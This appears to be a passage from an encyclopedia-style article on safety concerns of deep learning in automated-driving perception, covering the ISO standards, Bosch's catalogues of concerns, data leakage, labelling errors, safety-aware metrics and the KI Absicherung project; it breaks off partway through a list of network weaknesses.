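# Safety concerns specific to deep learning in safety-critical perception

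## How learned perception fails, and what engineers call a safety concern

Deep learning in safety-critical perception is the use of deep neural networks to work out, from camera images and other sensor data, what surrounds a machine that could hurt someone, such as a car, a train or a drone. A perception network can overlook a pedestrian even when every component works as built. Car makers had developed their safety methods for parts that break, so engineers needed a vocabulary for weaknesses that come with the learned model itself. They call the underlying causes of these weaknesses safety concerns. Since 2020, companies, research projects and standards committees have published lists of safety concerns, mostly for automated driving.

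### What a perception network computes

A perception network takes in the brightness values of a camera image's pixels, or the coordinates of a cloud of points from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, and the last produces the prediction. In object detection, the prediction is a set of bounding boxes, rectangles that each have a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence value. In semantic segmentation, it is a class for every pixel, such as road, car or person. Other parts of the vehicle use this output, such as a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame and a planner that decides when to brake.

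*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the car-parts maker Bosch, describes the task as estimating a conditional probability, p(Y = y | X = x), which is the probability of each possible answer y given the image x. Developers choose an architecture, a data set and a training objective, but nobody writes the rules that lead from image to answer. The training process determines the rest by picking up correlations between pixels and labels.

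### Training on an average

The data set consists of N samples, each an input x with an annotation y, such as the boxes that a human labeller has drawn around the people in a picture. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the annotation on one sample. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ in small steps so that the average loss falls:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

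Developers would like to minimise the network's expected loss over every input it will ever receive. Nobody knows that quantity, so they minimise the average loss over a sample instead, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation.

The substitution is valid only if the samples are independent of one another and come from the same fixed distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Willers and colleagues note that a test score likewise generalises only if the training data, the test data and the later inputs are all i.i.d. samples of one distribution. Driving data fit this condition poorly, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, test cars drive the same streets repeatedly, and the streets change after the recording ends. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Bosch's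 revision of the 2020 paper, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues add that even an approximately i.i.d. sample is very hard to obtain from a distribution with so many dimensions, especially in its tails, where the rare events are.

Even when the training data are perfectly representative, a low average loss can hide rare but dangerous failures. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The ordinary loss reflects only the probability, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, because every sample counts the same. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, makes no distinction between labelling a person as road and labelling a bus as a truck. Suppose a data set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A network that misses all 20 and finds everybody else has found 99.8% of the pedestrians, and correcting those 20 errors would barely lower the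 average loss. Developers can weight the loss by severity, which requires them to choose the weights, or train on extra copies of the dangerous cases, so that the training data no longer reflect how often those cases occur on the road.

### Why no one can specify "pedestrian" in pixels

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification, and testers check the program against it. A first attempt at specifying a pedestrian detector might use a dictionary definition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's, "a person going on foot", and considers replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to capture what the engineers mean. Read literally, the dictionary definition would exclude someone in a wheelchair. "Person" is a better word, but it does not close the gap between a concept and the image data in which a system has to find it.

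There are 256 to the power of one million possible greyscale images with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels, a number about 2.4 million digits long. To define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, someone would have to state which of those images contain one, at any distance, in any clothes, half hidden behind a van or against a low sun. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, attribute the difficulty to human categories, which rules can only partly define and which also need examples. They argue that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable" and that this is a reason to use machine learning for it.

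Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest using the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall to reject any taller detection. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify a pedestrian" into the requirement that no box be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers can test this only on images where someone has already decided who is a pedestrian and where their outline runs.

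A training set cannot replace a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) observe that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. They also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, would remain usable without a specification or without software that people can read, giving more weight to strongly recommended methods. With readable software but no specification, 50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remain usable. With a specification but unreadable software, the shares are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. They scored the two problems separately, but a perception network has both.

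### Faults, and failures without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its methods are meant to prevent or control random hardware failures, such as a failing sensor, and systematic failures, such as a software bug. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the standard's definitions with those of later standards and finds an implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. These methods can fail to catch a network that misses a person, because the chip has done every multiplication correctly, the code has run as written, the parameters are the ones that training produced, and the error is among the small percentage that the developers measured and expected.

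ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. ISO defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system that works as built. ISO gives as examples the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO 21448 defines the source of harm as hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, rather than malfunctioning behaviour as in ISO 26262, so a car's failure to brake for a person counts whether or not anything in the car has broken.

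The division between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and separates them because they require different measures. In 2017, two years before the first edition of the SOTIF standard, Salay and colleagues counted a bad training set or a badly chosen network topology as a fault, and recommended changes to ISO 26262 to deal with it. But the separation has a practical basis, because errors in a trained network can't be fixed the way a programmer fixes a bug, by correcting the line of code that causes it.

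A missed person or a false alarm is hard to interpret without knowing where the system is supposed to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specific conditions for which the makers specify a driving system, such as motorways in daylight up to a given speed. ISO allows these conditions to be spatial, temporal or environmental, and includes conditions of the vehicle itself. Engineers describe an ODD in words, but the network receives pixels, so a data set can match every item in the description (rain, night, roundabouts) and still differ from the real road in ways that no one thought to list. Koopman and Widen add that a manufacturer could rely on a human driver to stay within the limits, whereas a driverless vehicle has to enforce them itself and needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden change puts it outside them.

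### From a safety concern to hazardous behaviour

Abrecht and colleagues add a first link, the safety concern, to the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. A safety concern is the underlying reason for a weakness. It gives rise to a functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) divides into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers wrote down. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier.

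A functional insufficiency can lie dormant for a long time until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion. The result at the component level is called an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as examples. An output insufficiency, alone or together with the errors of other components, may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

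Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with two stop-sign examples. In one, the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead the network. In the other, the vehicle encounters a sign that requires a stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The second example also has a harmless variant.

| Link in the chain | Patch in the scene | Unfamiliar sign | Unfamiliar sign, harmless error |
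|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | Brittleness: small changes in the input can change the output greatly | No similar signs in the training data | No similar signs in the training data |
| Functional insufficiency | The network's recognition of stop signs breaks down on adversarial inputs | The network does not generalise to this kind of sign | The network does not generalise to this kind of sign |
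| Triggering condition | The patch | The sign at the roadside | The sign at the roadside |
| Output insufficiency | The network misses the stop sign | The network fails to recognise the sign | The network takes it for a different sign that also requires a stop |
| Behaviour of the vehicle | It may drive on | It may drive on | It stops |

In the last column, the network is wrong but the car does the right thing. A test that counts misclassified signs would still record an error. The concern remains, because the network may classify the next unfamiliar sign as a speed limit. Abrecht and colleagues write that a network may well be right about an input unlike any in its training data, but that a steady supply of such inputs makes mistakes, and with them hazardous behaviour, more likely.

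The first two columns end in the same missed sign but need different remedies. Training on adversarial examples might help against the patch, but it would do little for a sign missing from the training data. For that, Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unfamiliar inputs during operation. This difference in remedies is their main reason for starting from concerns instead of wrong outputs.

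Both examples fit the model more easily than they fit the standard. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Someone who sticks a patch on a sign alters the street, not the car, so it is debatable which standard covers the attack. ISO uses a case very similar to the unfamiliar sign, an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, to illustrate an insufficiency of specification, while Abrecht and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Either may be right in a given project, and an engineer who corrects only the specification or only the training data may leave the other cause in place.

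Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty crossing has behaved hazardously but hurt nobody. Harm occurs only if other conditions are present in the scenario, such as a cyclist on the crossing road, and control is not regained in time.

### Two definitions of a safety concern

The two Bosch papers define "safety concern" differently. Willers and colleagues (2020) define safety concerns as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system". They include both direct roots of functional insufficiencies and black-box-like characteristics that make it hard to assess whether the system is safe. Abrecht and colleagues (2024) include only the first kind, defining a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in the network.

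Their own list does not quite fit the shorter definition. It includes incomprehensibility, because a network nobody can understand limits the safety argument and leaves evaluators with little more than statistical tests of a black box. But being hard to understand does not make a network miss pedestrians. The list also includes leakage between training and test data, which mainly makes the measured performance unreliable. The wider definition therefore fits both lists better. It defines a safety concern as an underlying property of a network, its data or its evaluation that can make the system unsafe or its safety hard to show. When engineers act on a concern that causes errors, they can check for fewer errors afterward, but if the concern hides errors, a lower count may not show any improvement.

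### Safety cases and mitigations

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case, also called an assurance case, as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Under ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki describe it, the safety case lists the hazards and the safety goals that address them, traces each goal through increasingly detailed requirements, and ends with the verification and test results. It also has to argue that the hazards and requirements are complete enough. A perception network interrupts this chain because the detailed requirements are missing. UL 4600 is broader in scope, but Koopman and Widen point out that it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means for their system.

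On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach and a safety management system.

A mitigation is any measure in data, training, testing, architecture or operation meant to reduce a safety concern. Engineers who pair a concern with a mitigation are claiming that the measure acts on that cause, and so proposing evidence for the safety case. The pairs are rarely one to one. For example, Abrecht and colleagues mention both adversarial training and sensor fusion (combining several sensors) against adversarial examples, and fusion also helps with predictions that flicker from frame to frame. Willers and colleagues paired all nine of their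 concerns with mitigations, but called it an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated. Many of the methods produce a score on some indicator, but in many cases no analysis can determine the threshold at which the network becomes safe.

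## Bosch's catalogue: nine concerns with mitigations, then fourteen without

Oliver Willers, Sebastian Sudholt, Shervin Raafatnia and Stephanie Abrecht wrote the 2020 catalogue in Bosch's automated driving division. They thought most earlier work had stayed at the level of general safety goals, and wanted a short list at the level where machine-learning engineers make decisions. The catalogue has nine safety concerns, ten mitigation approaches and a table linking them. Abrecht and Raafatnia then revised the list with Alexander Hirsch and Matthias Woehrle. Their version, published as a preprint in 2023 and a journal article in 2024, has fourteen concerns and no such table.

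### Nine concerns and ten mitigations

Six of the nine concerns are about the network and the world it operates in. The recorded data may represent the real world poorly, and the world keeps changing after training. Nobody can follow how the network reaches its outputs or knows how it will behave in rare critical situations. The network is also brittle, and its confidence values are unreliable. The other three concerns are about how developers separate, label and score their data.

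One of the ten mitigations Willers and colleagues propose is to collect data in two steps. Engineers first write down what the ODD contains, such as weather, road types, objects and camera mounting tolerances, and check that the recordings contain these variations in the right proportions. They then search the raw data for gaps that this description would miss, for example with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

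Grey-box methods expose part of a network's workings, such as the image regions that contributed most to a decision. Developers also analyse test results throughout development to find systematic weaknesses. They include images on which the network was right but very uncertain, because it may have been right by luck. For updates after release, vehicles send unusual recordings back, developers train and validate a new version, and the car receives it over the air or in a workshop. The network doesn't learn in the car, where there is little computing power for checking a changed network and hardly any labelled data.

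| Safety concern (2020) | Paired mitigations |
|---|---|
| Recorded data represent the real world badly | Justified data collection; confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; labelling guidelines |
| The world changes after training | Confidence output; updates after release |
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches its outputs | Grey-box methods |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | Justified data collection; confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; updates after release |
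| Confidence values are unreliable | Confidence output; grey-box methods; testing |
| Brittleness | Confidence output; a stated model of possible attacks, with defences; testing; analysis of test results; updates after release |
| Test data are too similar to training data | Guidelines for dividing the data |
| Labels are poor | Labelling guidelines |
| Metrics ignore safety | Evaluation with respect to safety |

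Of the 24 pairs in this table, confidence output accounts for five and testing for four. Confidence output appears so often because it can help whatever the cause of an error. If a network reports low confidence, the car can rely more on another sensor, hand over to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre. But unreliable confidence is itself one of the nine concerns, and a network that reports high confidence on things it has never seen would undermine the mitigation of four others. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that a common type of network can report arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from its training data. A changed world or a rare situation can easily produce such inputs.

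Four concerns have only one mitigation each: incomprehensible behaviour, data separation, labelling and metrics. For the last three, the mitigation is close to the concern rephrased as an instruction. For example, because labels may be poor, developers should have labelling guidelines. This entry in the table gives little information, since the mitigation's effectiveness depends on what the guidelines contain.

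The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mitigation. Better data can remove a cause of errors, testing can only reveal errors, and confidence output limits the consequences of those that remain. The table pairs testing with unreliable confidence without explanation, while the text connects testing only with unrepresentative data, rare situations and brittleness. Presumably testing would compare the reported confidence with how often the network is right on test images.

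### Testing for known and unknown problems

Willers and colleagues count two activities as testing. In targeted testing, engineers look for problems that they already know or can predict. They can draw on HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a standard procedure for finding risks in complex systems. Other researchers had adapted it to computer vision, producing a large catalogue of situations known to be difficult. A team can compare its test data against this catalogue and might add images with blur, smudges on the windscreen or bad exposure. Search-based testing automates part of the work by varying conditions and looking for combinations in which the network fails. It usually needs artificial images, which may differ from real ones in their pixel statistics even if they look realistic to people. The team then has to show that the results carry over to real images, which is hard.

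Random field testing is for problems that nobody has thought of. Engineers can't put these on a list, so they record data at random within the ODD and hope to come across them. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises once per million kilometres on average, independently of what happened before. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* million kilometres is

$$P = 1 - e^{-n}$$

which is 63% after one million kilometres and 95% after three million. Even then the team may have only one or two examples, too few to estimate how often the network fails in that situation. There are also a great many such situations. Willers and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to cover them all by driving, and want field tests only in combination with other methods.

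Random and deliberately difficult test data need to stay separate, because a random sample estimates how the network will perform on the road, and adding difficult cases biases that estimate. If a network makes errors on 1% of 10,000 random images and 40% of 1,000 difficult ones, its combined error rate is about 4.5%, which doesn't measure its performance on the road or on difficult cases. Targeted tests can also miss critical cases, because a scene that seems ordinary to the engineers choosing the tests may be rare and critical for the network.

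### Leakage between training and test data

Developers usually divide their recordings into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set for the final score. The score is meaningful only if the test images are new to the network. Splitting video frames at random puts near-copies of test images into the training set, and driving through the same streets repeatedly has a similar effect. Developers can also leak information by checking the test score after every change and keeping whatever improves it. Reusing a test set is tempting because good labelled data are expensive.

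The mitigation is a written guideline for dividing the data. Willers and colleagues suggest keeping consecutive frames in the same set and recording test data on other days and in other places, and they want someone to review the split against the guideline. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset in which each city belongs to only one set. They also recommend a hold-out set that developers never see. Some information about this set still leaks if people can repeatedly submit networks and see their scores, as in machine-learning competitions. According to a study that Abrecht and colleagues cite, this does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong network, but the measured performance can still be unreliable.

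Separating training and evaluation data by place matters a lot, but two widely used driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, are divided only by time. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples in nuScenes lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares are about 45% and 42%. This does little harm in object detection, since a division by time already keeps the same car from appearing in the same position in both sets. But networks that draw a map of the surrounding road from sensor data can recognise the place and reproduce the map they saw in training. When the data were divided into separate areas, some of these methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, the standard score from 0 to 100.

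Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same problem in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In its original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographically separate one, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. Three models that use cameras or other sensors scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower after training on the separate split. A model that receives only the car's own motion scored 1.5 points lower, which suggests how much of the drop comes from the different mix of training scenes alone. DiffusionDrive had the largest drop, with a gap of 6.9 points in places covered by the original split's training drives and 0.7 points elsewhere.

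Poh and colleagues also report contrary evidence from an earlier group, which removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop for one of the same models. That group's benchmark partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Two other models scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh when Poh and colleagues left the city out of training and tested on the original recordings. They leave open whether the inflation persists in re-rendered scenes. Their figures also don't apply directly to a pedestrian detector, which gains less from remembering the road layout.

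Engineers can automate part of the check. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that computes a perceptual hash for each image, a short code that is similar for images that look alike, and compares the codes across the training and test sets. This should find near-copies, but it will probably miss the same junction recorded from another lane in winter. To catch that, a team needs the coordinates of its recordings. How strictly the two sets must be separated also depends on the product. A shuttle that only drives one route will see the same buildings in service as in training, so test drives on that route on other days would be a fair test.

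### Labels

Labelling errors can do harm in both training and testing. If a labeller overlooks a pedestrian in a training image, the network learns to treat such people as background. If the same thing happens in a test image, detecting the pedestrian counts as a false alarm and missing them doesn't count as an error. Test results can thus make a network look better or worse than it is. Abrecht and colleagues extend the concern to labels that come from other sensors or from algorithms. They also mention that a little label noise in training can help a network generalise.

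The paired mitigation is a strict labelling guideline for the specific task, with checks that labellers follow it. Willers and colleagues also want labellers to record conditions such as the weather, so that engineers can count how often each condition in the ODD occurs. Their table therefore lists labelling guidelines a second time, beside unrepresentative data.

Even a data set that researchers have used for years can have many faulty labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowd workers check the pedestrians in KITTI, a well-known driving data set, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Instead of deciding only whether something was a pedestrian, the workers answered two questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, which made their answers less ambiguous. Software that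 searches for label errors helped the researchers correct hundreds of them, but the best methods still missed up to 66% of the errors.

A year later, much of the same team relabelled all the object classes in KITTI and parts of three other data sets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) report 60% more objects in KITTI, but only 5% more in Cityscapes. Many of the new objects in KITTI are tiny, and some lie in regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked as "don't care". The missing objects that are at least 40 pixels high, and on which the new annotators largely agreed, amount to 2.4% of the original labels. Much of the increase therefore comes from different rules about what to label.

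But the rules greatly affect the scores. RT-DETR-L, a detector fine-tuned on the original data, reached an average precision of 78.5 on KITTI's old labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, improved from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable. That holds on most of the data, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from fourth to first among the six detectors. A team choosing a network by its KITTI score could therefore choose differently depending on which labels it used.

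A good guideline is also hard to write. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from companies and research institutes about labelling for automated driving. Participants described a conflict between keeping guidelines short enough to use and covering every case. One unclear point was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Labelling guidelines still have to specify what a pedestrian is, which machine learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Teams often changed the rules after labelling had begun and sent finished batches back for correction. Some had saved money by halving the number of manual reviews, and wrong labels then went unnoticed in the unchecked data. One interviewee estimated that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have.

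### Metrics that ignore safety

Willers and colleagues consider a car with automatic emergency braking that is travelling at 30 km/h when its network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take about a minute to reach the pedestrian, so the network has many more images in which to detect them. The car could stop within about 13 metres if its brakes act after one second and slow it by 7 metres per second squared. But recall, the share of real objects that a network detects, counts this miss the same as a miss of someone directly in front of the car.

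They conclude that common metrics will inevitably make a network look less safe than it is. That is too strong, because an average can also make a network look safer than it is. Suppose two networks each find 90 of 100 pedestrians, but one misses ten at the horizon and the other misses ten at the next crossing. Both have a recall of 90%, although the second is more dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues add that a test set with too many large, fully visible objects is an unreliable guide to performance in the field, since the easy cases hide the difficult ones.

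The mitigation is to evaluate the network for the function it serves. For an emergency brake, the network should detect every safety-relevant object, or at least report low confidence so that the car can respond. Willers and colleagues also suggest looking at errors over time. A tracker can bridge a single frame in which the network misses a pedestrian, but a gap of several frames is more serious. At ten images per second, a car at 30 km/h travels about 8 metres during ten missed frames, more than half of its stopping distance.

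The remaining question is which objects are relevant. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the proposals into three groups, based on distance, time and reachability. Distance is the simplest criterion. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), an object is critical if it is closer to the car than a calculated safety distance. The best-known time-based measure is time-to-collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. In the Bosch example it is 60 seconds. Time-to-collision takes motion into account, but usually assumes that road users keep their speed and direction, as *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out. Under that assumption, a child waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they step out.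 Reachability analysis avoids this problem by considering every position a road user could reach within a given time, but it treats many more people as relevant.

A score can then account for relevance in several ways. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes separate recall values for objects with different collision risks, so that good results on harmless objects can't compensate for bad results on dangerous ones. *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of a possible collision, and gives the example of a car 50 metres behind, driving the other way, which a network can safely miss. The position of a detected object also matters, because if the network's box doesn't reach the side of an obstacle that faces the car, the car has less room than it assumes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) explains that common overlap measures treat this much like other position errors. One alternative is to run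 the planner on both the network's output and the true objects, and compare the two plans.

All these scores depend on assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings. With the same brakes and delay, a car at 130 km/h needs almost 130 metres to stop instead of 13, so a network that is good enough for one function may be inadequate for another.

### The revision: fourteen concerns in four categories

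Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns by origin so that an organisation can assign each one to the right team. They keep six of the nine original concerns, split or widen the other three into six, and add two.

| Category | Safety concern (2024) | Origin in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | No one can specify the ODD in full detail | Split from unrepresentative data |
| Open world | Data do not cover the whole ODD | Split from unrepresentative data |
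| Open world | The world changes over time | Kept |
| Data | Leakage during development | Kept |
| Data | Poor labels | Kept |
| Data | Biases in the data | Split from unrepresentative data |
| Data | Development data differ from the data in use (domain mismatch) | Split from unrepresentative data |
| Network | Side effects of choices in building the model | New |
| Network | Uncertainty is hard to quantify | Widened from unreliable confidence |
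| Network | Brittleness | Kept |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | Kept |
| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation do not match | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Evaluation ignores safety | Widened from metrics that ignore safety |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions in rare cases | Kept |

The biggest change is that unrepresentative data is now four concerns, which call for different work. If the ODD description is incomplete, engineers need recordings from varied real situations, in the hope of capturing details that nobody specified. If wheelchair users are rare in the data because they are rare on the street, developers may add examples, which can affect the network's performance on everybody else. Developers can often control a mismatch that comes from a different camera or from artificial images. They can't control new vehicles or fashions,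 so changes over time remain a separate concern, even though some of the same monitoring methods help with both.

The first new concern, "idiosyncrasies of the model building process", is about the developers' own choices. In 2020 the authors treated training as a black box, but in the revision they warn that it can solve one problem and create another. For example, training on adversarial examples may reduce performance on ordinary images or make the network less robust to some kinds of image corruption. Developers also decide how heavily to weight rare cases and how to combine several losses. Abrecht and colleagues want them to justify these decisions with evidence about possible side effects.

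The other addition uses a model with three circles, which stand for a system's intended, specified and actual behaviour. Since nobody programs a perception network's behaviour directly, all three can diverge without anybody having made a clear mistake. Two networks with the same loss can have entirely different weaknesses, which tests may not reveal. Abrecht and colleagues admit that one could leave intentions and requirements to systems engineering, but they include the concern to get safety, systems and machine-learning engineers to talk to one another.

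By their account, only the data and network categories are specific to deep learning, and the other two apply to any component of an automated vehicle. So a better network would not remove all fourteen concerns.

### Why the mitigations are gone

The revision is meant to describe the problem and leave the solutions to later work. Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers can derive the concerns from the application and the network's task, and reuse them across projects. Mitigations usually need a concrete system, and teams must adapt them for each new use. Abrecht and colleagues also prefer to keep concerns and mitigations separate because the two rarely match one to one. They criticise a well-known list of problems in machine-learning safety for including both robustness, which is a problem, and monitoring, which is a response to problems. If the list contains only concerns, developers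 of a mitigation can say which concerns it addresses and how far.

This argument is reasonable for a reference list, but it leaves less for an engineer who needs a starting point. The revised text still mentions scattered measures, such as sensor fusion, hold-out sets and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs, but it lacks the overview that showed one mitigation for incomprehensible behaviour and five for brittleness.

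An engineer could try to carry over the 24 old pairs of concern and mitigation. Fifteen belong to the six concerns that stayed the same, and four to the two that became wider. The other five belong to unrepresentative data, which four concerns replaced, and the engineer would have to work out which pairs fit each one. Labelling guidelines, for instance, help to measure how well the data cover the ODD, but they don't help when the data were recorded with a different camera from the one in the car. The two entirely new concerns have no old pairs to carry over.

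Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, chose the opposite approach. They started from five limitations of networks, such as a lack of robustness, and gave each one a risk rating and a treatment. For example, they rate an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail as a high risk, and recommend more varied training data and a detector for unfamiliar inputs. They rate late perception output as a low risk, which a manufacturer can accept if it monitors the delay. To do this, they had to assume a specific system, with camera images, separate modules for perception and planning, and a car that can drive itself at least under limited conditions. This supports the claim that mitigations depend on a concrete system, and shows that a list becomes much more useful once that system is specified. Their five limitations do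 not include leakage or metrics that ignore safety, so a team that used only their list could overlook both.

### What the lists do not cover

Willers and colleagues covered robots and drones as well as cars, and thought many of their concerns would hold for other kinds of machine learning. The revision by Abrecht and colleagues covers only perception for automated driving, in a system without component faults. They assume that the sensors and how the system combines them do not change, and that people use the vehicle as intended, which excludes taking a car designed for motorways onto a mountain road.

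They also consider only networks that produce detailed output, such as boxes or a class for every pixel, which excludes classifiers that assign one label to a whole image. They leave out recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, and systems with a feedback loop, in which the output influences later inputs. Training has to be supervised, although part of the data may lack human labels. They expect end-to-end driving, where learning extends from the sensor data to the planned path, to raise challenges that are not on their list. The models in the NAVSIMv1 experiments are end-to-end, and leakage still affected them.

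## The KI Absicherung project and the lists of network weaknesses behind it

Bosch was one of 24 partners in KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a German research project on how to show that a neural network in an automated car is safe enough. The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022 with a budget of 41 million euros, of which Germany's economics ministry paid 19.2 million. The partners merged Bosch's 2020 catalogue with two other lists of network weaknesses, then tried to connect the weaknesses to mitigations and to evidence that the mitigations work.

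### The partners and their plan

*Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), Fraunhofer IAIS's announcement of the results, lists four car makers, five suppliers, seven technology companies and eight research institutions in the consortium. Volkswagen led the project. Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for data analysis and artificial intelligence, was the deputy leader and coordinated the scientific work.

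Several of the partners compete with one another, and they wanted a method that the whole industry could accept. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the supplier Valeo's final report on its part in the project, describes the goal as a first workable way of assuring AI modules, one that experts would recognise. Nagel compares this to a black box gradually turning a lighter grey, so that engineers can observe, assess and influence its behaviour. Some risk would remain, but engineers could estimate it better.

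The work had four technical parts: the detector, artificial data, mitigations, and the overall safety argument. Nagel writes that almost all of it had to run in parallel because 36 months was a short time. The plan called for first versions of every class of mitigation after 18 months, but for a first derivation of the network's requirements from the safety goals only after 24 months. After six months the partners had sketched what the safety argument would need, but many developers must still have started on a mitigation before anybody had worked out in detail which requirement it should help to meet.

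### Pedestrian detection on artificial images

The partners limited the project to a single use case, pedestrian detection. According to Nagel, the car industry has long been interested in this task partly because pedestrians make up a large share of people killed in traffic.

This one task had several versions. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk by the Volkswagen engineer Hüger (2021), lists five, each with a different partner. Intel worked on semantic segmentation, and Opel on two-dimensional boxes in the image. ZF worked on separating the pixels of one person from those of the next, BMW on placing a three-dimensional box around each person, and Heidelberg University on estimating body pose. These outputs support different safety claims. Semantic segmentation can show that there are people in front of the car without showing how many, and a two-dimensional box does not directly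 give a distance.

Much of the data came from computer graphics. A rendering program places each pedestrian in the scene and can output the outlines itself, so nobody has to draw them by hand and no labeller can overlook someone. Engineers can also create scenes that would be too dangerous to record, or change the weather while leaving everything else the same. Hüger describes a continuous process in which the partners worked out which images they needed for validation, specified them and had them generated.

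A detector that finds artificial pedestrians may still miss real ones. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Houben, Abrecht and colleagues call adapting a network from artificial to real data one of the core challenges. Valeo studied how to keep a network's performance stable when the quality of the artificial images changes, and also ran some of its detectors on KITTI's real recordings. A safety argument that rests on tests with artificial images needs separate evidence comparing the detector's performance on artificial and real images.

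### Five missing properties

One of the two lists that the partners used besides Bosch's came from Valeo and Volkswagen. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (HAD stands for highly automated driving), name five properties that perception networks lack:

- **Generalisation.** Performance drops when the input comes from a different distribution than the training data, for example when a network trained on European cities operates in Asia, or when the camera sits at a different angle.
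- **Robustness.** Performance drops when something disturbs the input, such as dust or squashed insects on the lens, data lost in transmission, or an adversarial attack.
- **Explainability.** Nobody can state rigorously which features and rules led to a decision.
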